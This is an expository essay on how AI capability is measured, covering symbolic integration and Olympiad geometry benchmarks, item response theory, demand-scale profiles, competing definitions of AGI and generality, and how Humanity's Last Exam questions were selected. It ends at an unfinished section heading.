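The neural network could do badly on problems made differently from those it was trained on. Lample and Charton trained one version only on problems made backwards, and it solved 99.7 per cent of new ones made the same way. On problems made forwards, by writing random functions and keeping those that another program could integrate, its score fell to 27.5 per cent. It failed on simple functions such as x⁵ sin x, which a patient student can integrate by parts five times and a program that uses the method of unknown coefficients can integrate immediately. Training on a mixture of problems raised the network's score on the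 forward set to 94.3 per cent. A problem's difficulty for machines therefore depends on the machine and its training, and "hard for machines" is nearly as incomplete a description as "hard".

Neither 84.0 nor 99.7 per cent is a reliable measure of general skill at integration. Mathematica scored 98.3 per cent on another set of 2,425 integrals, which Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues made by multiplying elementary functions together in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021). *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) questions whether the network's test problems were independent of its training problems, since many expressions in such a collection are very similar, some differing only in their coefficients. Lample and Charton gave no scores for people, so we can only guess how people would do. Most would probably do badly,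 because the backward problems were about 70 symbols long on average.

### Olympiad geometry by algebra

In Olympiad geometry, a machine's performance can be compared with people's. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tests a procedure that the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. The procedure turns a geometry problem into algebra and doesn't use a diagram.

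A school theorem shows the idea. If one side of a triangle is a diameter of a circle and the third corner is on the circle, the angle at that corner is a right angle. With the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third corner at (x, y), the corner lies on the circle if x² + y² − 1 = 0. The angle is a right angle if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0, which multiplies out to the same equation, so the theorem is true. An Olympiad problem gives many more equations, and the program divides the polynomial for the conclusion by those for the hypotheses, one after another. If the remainder is zero, the conclusion follows, except in special cases such as a triangle whose corners all lie on one line. The procedure doesn't need the extra lines that a contestant often has to think of drawing.

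The test set had 30 problems adapted from Olympiads since 2000. Sinha and colleagues translated 26 of them by hand into a form the software could read; the other four could not be translated. The program solved 15. It took less than five seconds on a laptop for 14 of these and three minutes for the other. When the program failed to solve a problem, the laptop had usually run out of memory.

| Solver | Problems solved out of 30 |
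|---|---|
| Wu's method | 15 |
| Average contestant | 15.2 |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 |
| Wu's method with two older rule-based methods | 21 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 |

AlphaGeometry is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model suggests extra points and lines and a rule-based program does the deductions. Wu's method, a procedure from 1978, solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry missed, bringing their combined total to 27. On its own, Wu's method did as well as the average contestant, and these contestants are among the best young mathematicians in the world.

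The comparison makes the programs look better than they are, because the set left out problems that their geometry language could not express. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems in the set, or 83 per cent. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that it solved only 54 per cent of all Olympiad geometry problems since 2000, while the second version solved 84 per cent. Geometry is also only part of the Olympiad, and Wu's method would not help with a problem about seating guests around a table.

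### Wolfram Alpha by itself

Narrow programs have gone beyond school contests, and some have settled open mathematical problems. However, the only published benchmark run of Wolfram Alpha by itself appears to be in *ComputeGPT* (Lewis and Jiao, 2023). Lewis and Jiao were comparing their chatbot, which answers numerical questions by writing and running Python code, with other systems. Their problems covered arithmetic, algebra, calculus and geometry. They separated "straightforward" problems from word problems, which needed several steps or some complex reasoning.

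| System | Straightforward | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfram Alpha | 83.3% | 15% | 56% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 46.6% | 50% | 48% |
| GPT-4, through Bing | 63.3% | 65% | 64% |
| ComputeGPT | 100% | 95% | 98% |

The percentages fit a set of 50 problems, 30 of them straightforward and 20 in words. If so, Wolfram Alpha solved 25 of the straightforward problems and 3 of the word problems. The set was small, and Lewis and Jiao chose the problems to test their own program, so the 98 per cent deserves some suspicion. The gap between Wolfram Alpha's two scores is more believable because it is large and fits how the parser works. The wording accounted for nearly all of that gap, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 each did about equally well on both groups.

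Wolfram Alpha alone seems to have no published scores on the best-known sets of hard problems, and running it on many of them would be pointless. The Olympiad requires proofs, which it cannot attempt, so a score of zero would reflect the kind of input it accepts more than the difficulty of the mathematics. Law and medical exams are also unsuitable, because a paragraph about a client or a patient doesn't translate into an expression it can evaluate. Researchers have mostly tested it as a tool for language models. In *MATHSENSEI* (2024), for example, a model wrote the queries and read the replies, and adding Wolfram Alpha improved the model's results by 8.1 per cent on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

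### A formula that works for people

Psychologists have a standard way of putting people and problems on one scale, which they call item response theory. An item is a single test question. A common version of the theory gives the chance that a person answers an item correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

- P is the probability of a correct answer, between 0 and 1.
- θ, the Greek letter theta, is the person's ability. Test makers usually set the average at 0 and count in standard deviations, so someone with θ = 1 is better than about 84 per cent of people.
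- b is the difficulty of the item, on the same scale as ability. A person whose θ equals b has a 50 per cent chance.
- a is the item's discrimination, a positive number for how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.
- exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z.

Suppose a person with θ = 1 answers two items, both with a = 1.5. The easy item has b = 0 and might be a question about which ocean is larger. The hard item has b = 3 and might be the integral of √(tan x). For the ocean question, a(θ − b) is 1.5 × (1 − 0) = 1.5, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82 per cent. For the integral, a(θ − b) is 1.5 × (1 − 3) = −3, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(3)), or about 5 per cent.

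Suppose a tool always gets the integral right and the ocean question wrong. No value of θ fits this pattern, because the formula always makes the odds of success on the ocean question exp(1.5 × 3), or about 90, times the odds on the integral. For the tool to have a good chance on the integral, θ must be well above 3, which makes success on the ocean question almost certain. For the tool to be likely to fail the ocean question, θ must be well below 0, which leaves it almost no chance on the integral.

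The value of θ that best fits both results is 1.5, halfway between the two difficulties. At that value, the tool has about a 9.5 per cent chance of solving the integral and the same chance of missing the ocean question, so the chance of both is about 0.9 per cent, or 1 in 110. One such pair of results could be an accident. But if the tool solved five items like the integral and missed five like the ocean question, the probability would be about 1 in 16 billion even at the best θ.

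The problem is that test makers estimate b from the answers of a particular group. If they used a group of calculating programs instead of people, the integral would get a low b and the ocean question a high one, and the formula would fit the tool well but no longer fit people. Test makers could instead score each solver on two abilities, one for calculation and one for understanding questions. That would fit both people and tools, but they could no longer report a single number.

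### Language models miss some easy items

Language models were never as lopsided as Wolfram Alpha. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined several model families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Items that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But the models could not be trusted to avoid mistakes even on the easiest items, and this was still true of the larger models, which did better on hard ones. The Universitat Politècnica de València's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, gave a less mixed picture, stressing that the models' performance did not match people's sense of how difficult a task is.

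In terms of the formula, such a model has the order of difficulty roughly right and a curve that is too flat. The discrimination a normally belongs to an item, but one can also fit a curve to a single solver and let a describe how steeply its success falls as items get harder. These figures use θ = 1 and an invented slope for the model:

| Difficulty b | Person, a = 1.5 | Model with a flat curve, a = 0.5 |
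|---|---|---|
| −3 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 0 | 82% | 62% |
| 3 | 5% | 27% |

The model scores much higher than the person on the hard items, but it fails about one in eight of the items that the person almost never gets wrong. Someone who saw only the bottom row would badly overestimate the model.

The 2024 study tested models that are now several generations old. When it came out, Zhou and colleagues also posted dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes could show that the failures still happened, but not how often.

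### Separating the demands of a problem

Some of the same researchers then tried to replace the single difficulty number with a method called ADeLe. They described it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues), and published the finished paper in *Nature* in April 2026. The preprint rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding text, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. In one classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

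The scale for length deals with questions that are harder only because they are longer. Suppose a question has ten simple sums and is marked correct only if all ten answers are right. A solver that gets each sum right 95 per cent of the time will get the whole question right about 60 per cent of the time. The question is harder than a single sum, but it doesn't require a better grasp of arithmetic.

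GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions of each level. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and drew a curve for each model on each scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions where no other demand is higher. For knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3. It correctly answered 62 per cent of the questions used for that curve. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower that percentage to below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3.

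A problem's difficulty for a particular solver depends on how the problem's demands compare with the solver's abilities. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a problem demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, however good it is on the third scale, because the problem demands 4 on the second and the system has only 2. Nobody seems to have published an ability profile for Wolfram Alpha, but it would presumably be high for quantities and very low for understanding text.

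Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which questions each model would get right. Given one question that a model had answered correctly and one that it had missed, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On benchmarks that the predictor had not seen, it did so 75 per cent of the time. Rating each demand separately therefore makes much of a language model's seemingly erratic performance predictable, though plenty remains unpredictable. The battery contains only text, and only about 300 of its questions could be used to measure the understanding of other minds, so the profiles are less reliable for that ability.

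### What the 2026 studies found

In August 2026, *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared student and model results question by question, using more than 3,200 questions from each of two exams. The correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.32 on one exam and 0.33 on the other, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relation. Such correlations tend to be lower when models get most questions right, because there are few mistakes to compare. Still, a question's difficulty for students is only a weak clue to whether a model will miss it.

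In some areas, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines match more closely, with clear exceptions. *CogToM* (2026) tested models on many kinds of question about what other people think, see and feel. On most kinds, the models' accuracy roughly tracked how often two experts agreed on the answer. But on a group of tasks where the experts agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, the models' average accuracy was between 30 and 80 per cent, and it was lowest on questions about what someone can perceive. Expert agreement is only an indirect measure of how easy a question is, but experts seem unlikely to agree so often on questions they find difficult.

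*Artificial Effort* (2026) found something close to Moravec's original contrast. It gave 23 models the dull tasks that economists use in experiments to make participants work for their pay. The models averaged 100 per cent on addition and 94.1 per cent on decoding letters, but did poorly at counting the zeros in an image, which economists regard as less demanding than addition. Random distortions in the images made some tasks harder for the models, so part of their weakness was in reading the images.

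People and machines can also find the same task hard for different reasons. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled studies in which language models marked children's short written answers. The models did not reliably do worse on questions where human markers disagreed more. People disagree when the marking guide is vague or the answer is open to interpretation, whereas the models' errors often came from children's spelling or the wording of the instructions.

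Models are an unreliable guide to which questions people will find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of difficulty with the real difficulty for students and found a correlation of 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models agreed with one another more than with the students. Having models take the test in place of people can also mislead. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil, in which ten models consistently made the questions look easier than they were for students.

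The mismatches follow some pattern. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) used item response theory to compare people and models as judges of written summaries. Features of the summary and its source partly predicted which cases would be easy for people and hard for models. A test maker would therefore have some idea of where to look for a model's mistakes on easy questions, but would still have to include easy questions in the test.

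## Generality: range of tasks against height on one

A test could mix easy questions with hard ones and still cover only mathematics. The working definition of general intelligence requires a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't specify how wide the range must be or how well a system must do on each task. Researchers have proposed several exact definitions. Wolfram Alpha would not count as general under any of them, though for different reasons.

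Three imaginary systems make the definitions easier to compare. Each has a score from 0 to 100 in ten areas of ability, including mathematics.

- A scores 100 in mathematics and 0 in the other nine areas, like an idealised Wolfram Alpha.
- B scores 50 in every area.
- C scores 100 in nine areas, including mathematics, and 0 in the tenth.

On a hard mathematics test, A and C score the same and B scores lower. Someone who saw only those results could not tell that A can do nothing else.

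### Ten areas of ability

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus, scores real systems in this way. It takes its areas from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. Each area is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. These were the scores in October 2025:

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
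|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Choose k so that an integral equals 1 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
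| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, so no one could have inferred its worst weakness from its mathematics score. Newer models may have different strengths and weaknesses, but any of them could also have a serious weakness that can't be inferred from a high score in one area.

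Full marks in mathematics would give Wolfram Alpha 10 points out of 100. It would probably get fewer, because the arithmetic tasks include word problems, such as working out how many pens someone has after buying several bags, and Wolfram Alpha did badly on word problems in Lewis and Jiao's test. It would get a few more points for stored facts and quick sums.

Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a strength in one area can hide a weakness in another, and they call workarounds that do this "capability contortions". For example, a language model can read a very long text at once, so if a user pastes in last week's notes, the model will seem to remember last week. This workaround takes a lot of computation, and it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

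### Ways of averaging

Adding up ten areas worth 10 points each is equivalent to taking their arithmetic mean. A scores 10, B scores 50 and C scores 90. C looks almost general, but if its zero is in memory storage, it can't learn anything that lasts. *A Definition of AGI* gives this case as a reason to publish the whole ability profile along with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions, interprets the requirement to match a well-educated adult as applying to the full profile. On that reading, C fails because of its zero, whatever its total.

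*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) objects to averaging the scores because a strength can then make up for a missing ability. One alternative is the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. A single zero makes the product zero, so A and C both score 0, while B still scores 50.

Both means belong to one family. For scores s₁ to s₁₀ and a chosen number p, the formula is

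M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. Setting p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati calculates M for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
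| Hard mathematics test | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Arithmetic mean | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Fourati's average over p | about 1 | 50 | about 37 |

Fourati's method lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 (the total he used) to 24. He points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support because the two measures use different scales, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely the figures match.

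The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes near zero. If C's missing ability rises from 0 to 1 point out of 100, its geometric mean jumps from 0 to 63. A tenth of a point is enough to bring C level with B. The ranking therefore depends on distinguishing no ability from almost none, which a test with a few dozen questions can't do. Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth, because the formula would otherwise be undefined when p is negative. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 instead of 0.

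The harmonic mean penalizes a weak area more heavily. It gives C a score of about 9 when the weak area is at 1 point, and C overtakes B only when that area reaches about 9 points. Someone who thinks a nearly missing ability is as bad as a missing one should prefer the harmonic mean.

### A grid instead of an average

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that rates systems separately on height and range. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance.

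The grid has six rows. The bottom row is for software with no AI, and the next, "Emerging", is for the weakest AI systems. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, the other four rows are:

- Competent: as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: as good as the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: as good as the 99th percentile.
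- Superhuman: better than everyone.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the two column headings, in which "narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo is classed as Virtuoso Narrow. Wolfram Alpha also belongs in the narrow column, and its skill at integrals would put it near the top. A system that was better at integrals would rank higher in that column but would be no closer to the general one.

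A also goes in the narrow column. If a score of 50 means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, B is Competent and goes in the general column. C is harder to place. It reaches its level in nine areas out of ten, and a general system has to do so on most tasks. But the general column also includes learning new skills, so C doesn't belong there if its zero is in memory storage.

Two columns are too few for many systems. The household assistant in the earlier example could do or learn 40 of 100 kinds of task, which is too many for "narrow" and too few for "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for this and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse they are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* adds a middle column headed "Broad".

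### Who chooses the list

All these methods need someone to choose a list of tasks. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten areas back to a psychologist's table of 16 broad human abilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors dropped six physical or sensory abilities from that table because they wanted to measure the mind, not the body. This choice affects the total. If those six had been included with equal weight and GPT-5 had scored zero on each, its score would have been about 36 instead of 57.

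*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes nearly the opposite choice. Its generality score gives half the weight to sensing and moving, and splits the other half among four kinds of reasoning. A system with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50 out of 100, and one that could only do mathematics would score 12.5. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind grid, argues that existing efforts still miss part of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people, and it proposes another list.

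The choice of weights matters less for Wolfram Alpha than this disagreement suggests. With an arithmetic mean, A's score equals the percentage of the weight given to mathematics. A test maker could give A 80 points only by putting 80 per cent of the weight on mathematics, and readers would see at once that the test was mostly about mathematics.

The weights also matter less than the choice of average in deciding whether B or C is better. C's arithmetic mean stays above B's unless the area where C scores zero gets more than half of the total weight. Its geometric mean is zero however little weight that area gets. But any sensible way of combining the ten scores must rank C at least as high as A, because C matches A in mathematics and in the area where C scores zero, and beats A everywhere else.

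### Every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do without a chosen list by including every task that a computer could set. Their informal definition of intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program. An environment is whatever the agent acts on, and it responds with observations and rewards. The formal measure is

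Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

- π (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment. It fixes how likely each observation and reward is, given what has happened so far.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
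- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular simple computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means adding up the results for all the environments that a program can describe.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

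An environment much like one of theirs has two buttons. In round k, the agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) if it presses a different button from the one it pressed in the previous round. An agent that switches every round receives ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 and so on from the second round, so V = ½. An agent that always presses the same button receives nothing. Wolfram Alpha would also receive nothing, because it gives the same answer to the same input regardless of reward.

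An environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of complexity 40 has a weight of about one-trillionth. A specialist with perfect scores in a thousand environments of complexity 40 and zero everywhere else would have a Υ of less than one-billionth. Another agent could add more than ten thousand times that amount to its Υ by scoring 0.01 higher in a single environment of complexity 10. This is why Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score. They add that Kasparov, unlike Deep Blue, would still have been a formidable player if the rules of chess had changed.

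"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" ranks Deep Blue below a very simple learning program, which keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, and mostly repeats the actions that led to the most reward. By the same reasoning, this program would outrank Wolfram Alpha, though few people would call it more intelligent than either system. The ranking makes sense only as a claim about range, since the program can improve a little at almost any task.

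Complexity is different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that is also very easy, because it gives the agent the full reward whatever it does. In their view, a problem is difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. Lample and Charton's backward integrals are the opposite case, simple to describe but difficult to solve. The rules for differentiating a function fit on about a page, so a short program can generate these problems, but Wolfram Research's program for solving integrals runs to about 1,100 pages. Legg and Hutter's formula gives low weight to tasks that have long descriptions, and some of those tasks are easy.

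Legg and Hutter defend these weights with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next, which an IQ test would mark wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The example shows that people prefer simple patterns, but not that performance in simple environments should count for more in a measure of intelligence.

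The measure also depends on a human choice of reference machine. Someone could design a machine on which a one-bit program describes the task of solving integrals. That task would then have a weight of ½, and an integral solver would get a high score. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple reference machines, and expect the choice among those to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

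No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing the agent in environments made from randomly generated programs and weighting the results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test, which they say is not straightforward. Nobody knows how people would score, but Legg and Hutter think people might not do much better than some learning programs, because the human brain is specialised for human senses.

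### Success up to a level of difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues define generality as succeeding at all sorts of tasks up to some level of difficulty, because any agent with limited resources will fail at some tasks. They measure capability separately, so a child who can do nearly all easy tasks but no hard ones has high generality and low capability.

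Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, restate the idea as a formula. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves, and let h̄ be the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. With difficulty in whole levels, the spread S comes from

S² = Σ (h − h̄)² ψ(h),

and generality is 1/S. The less the successes spread out, the higher the generality. Suppose three systems take a test with ten levels of difficulty and the same number of tasks at each level:

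| Tasks solved | Average score | h̄ | S | Generality, 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at levels 1 to 5, none above | 50% | 3 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Half at every level | 50% | 5.5 | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| None at levels 1 to 5, all above | 50% | 8 | 3.2 | 0.32 |

These systems all have the same average score. The formula correctly rates the system with the clean cut-off above the patchy one. But it gives the same high rating to the system in the bottom row, which solves all the hard tasks and none of the easy ones, because it measures how closely the successes cluster, regardless of difficulty. That system isn't general by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' verbal definition, since it succeeds only on hard tasks. The formula is reliable only for systems that do well on the easiest tasks and get worse as difficulty rises, and a narrow tool may not fit that pattern.

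Wolfram Alpha does not meet the verbal definition either. At every level of difficulty, most kinds of task are not calculations, so it would fail most of them even at level 1. A test that contained only calculations would hide this. The difficulty scale must also suit the solver. Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources a task requires, and on such a scale some integrals that defeat most people might count as easy.

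### Whether people are general

Most of these definitions take people as the model of generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and a fourth author (2026) argue that people aren't general in any meaningful way. They think that people are good at what mattered to human survival and don't notice what they are bad at. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is often called the greatest chess player ever and is much better than other people. It isn't hard to write a program that can beat him, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

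They argue that a definition of AGI based on the human range, such as the one by Hendrycks and his co-authors, contradicts itself by calling a limited range general. They also argue that no system could meet a definition that covers everything computable, such as Legg and Hutter's. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single method works best on every problem, and add that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each.

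Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these, and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

They are right about that, but the working definition asks only for a wide range of tasks, not all of them. Carlsen loses to a chess engine at chess, but he could learn to cook, drive or fill in a tax form, and the engine couldn't. People need a word for that difference even if human abilities have limits. The theorem also weakens Legg and Hutter's measure less than it seems to. It gives equal weight to all problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, whereas Υ gives more weight to simple environments. The limits on time and energy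 are still a good reason to doubt that any real machine will come near the maximum.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and could also fill gaps in what people can do. They would measure how fast it learns new tasks, which is close to the researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. Wolfram Alpha would fail because it learns nothing by itself. But somebody would have to decide which tasks are important, and the proposal keeps much of the generality they object to, because "anything important that people do" covers a wide range of tasks.

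### Specialists, generalists and the word "intelligence"

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects to defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems because that definition doesn't settle whether an agent that does very well on one problem is more intelligent than an agent that does well on many. It also doesn't account for systems that do better on complex problems than on simple ones. He doubts that adding up results across environments will help, because nobody can list every environment, so any sample may differ from the world in which the agent will work. He proposes defining intelligence instead as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions.

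His question has no single answer, because someone with an integral to solve should prefer A, while someone who needs help with ten different jobs should prefer B. "Intelligent" can describe either strength, but B is clearly more "generally intelligent". That term doesn't settle the choice between B and C, because C is excellent at nine tasks and useless at the tenth. How bad that is depends on what the missing ability is and whether the other nine depend on it.

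Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality and dropping the word "intelligence" from evaluation. They say that people who test AI for intelligence usually assume three things: that a system should be able to do many things, that some fixed set of tasks can represent those things, and that a real property called intelligence explains success on them. They want to keep only the first assumption. As evidence, they show that language models that do well on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't always do well on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer.

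They also describe three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot to perform across all three sports, and it learns to adapt. The second trains only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" that will produce all three skills, and doesn't find it. The example illustrates their position but doesn't prove it, because they decided how each robot would turn out. If success on many tasks did have a common cause, a test of a few tasks could predict success on the others. Psychologists have long debated whether people have such a general factor.

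Without such a shortcut, testers can measure range only by sampling tasks. Dhar and colleagues define generality as a system's expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated collection, and ask for the sample to be diverse and representative. Someone still has to choose the collection, but this method makes the tester state that choice. If mathematics makes up a tenth of the collection, a perfect score in mathematics contributes a tenth of the maximum score, and the tester still has to measure performance on the other tasks.

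## Finding what a system cannot do is not measuring its intelligence

Many hard-problem tests include only questions that leading systems got wrong, rather than tasks drawn at random from a stated collection. This selection on failure makes both low scores and later rises in scores hard to interpret. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025.

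### How the organisers chose the questions

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, explain that leading models were scoring over 90 per cent on older academic tests, so those scores no longer distinguished the models. The organisers invited experts to write harder questions, and offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, on more than a hundred subjects, including classical ballet and quantum mechanics. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice and the rest have a short exact answer, so a program can mark them.

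Contributors had to try each question on leading models before submitting it. These were GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if no more than one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.

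| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to stump the models | over 70,000 |
| Questions that stumped them and went to expert reviewers | about 13,000 |
| Questions in the public set | 2,500 |

The reviewers had graduate degrees and worked in two rounds. In the second round, their marking guide gave a low mark to the category "Easy questions models got wrong". This category included questions that were hard for the models only because they required a large calculation and the models had no calculator. The organisers were thus trying to exclude the kind of question that Wolfram Alpha answers best.

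These counts give a very different impression of the models from their scores. The contributors were trying to write questions that the models would fail, but at least one model got the right answer in roughly four out of five attempts. The same models scored below 10 per cent on the questions that remained. The four in five isn't any single model's score, because one success among up to six models was usually enough to reject a question, and a contributor may have tried several versions of a question. But the final scores leave out the questions that were rejected because models answered them correctly.

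### The scores

Phan and colleagues describe the low scores as "partially by design". They write that a high score would show expert-level performance on academic questions with checkable answers, but would not alone suggest the ability to do research independently or "artificial general intelligence". So the organisers themselves reject the success claim for their own test. These were the first results:

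| Model | Score | Used to choose the questions? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | no |
| o1 | 8.0% | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | no |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | no |

The four models used to help choose the questions still scored above zero, mainly because a model can give a different answer each time it attempts the same question. A rise from 0 to 8 per cent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models have improved, and Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

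Scores have risen a great deal since. *ReThinker* (2026) reports about 25.4 per cent for Grok 4, and *Watson & Holmes* (February 2026) reports about 38 per cent for the top model on the public leaderboard. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025. Stronger models have come out since February, so the best score today is probably higher than 38 per cent.

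### Subject balance and wrong answers

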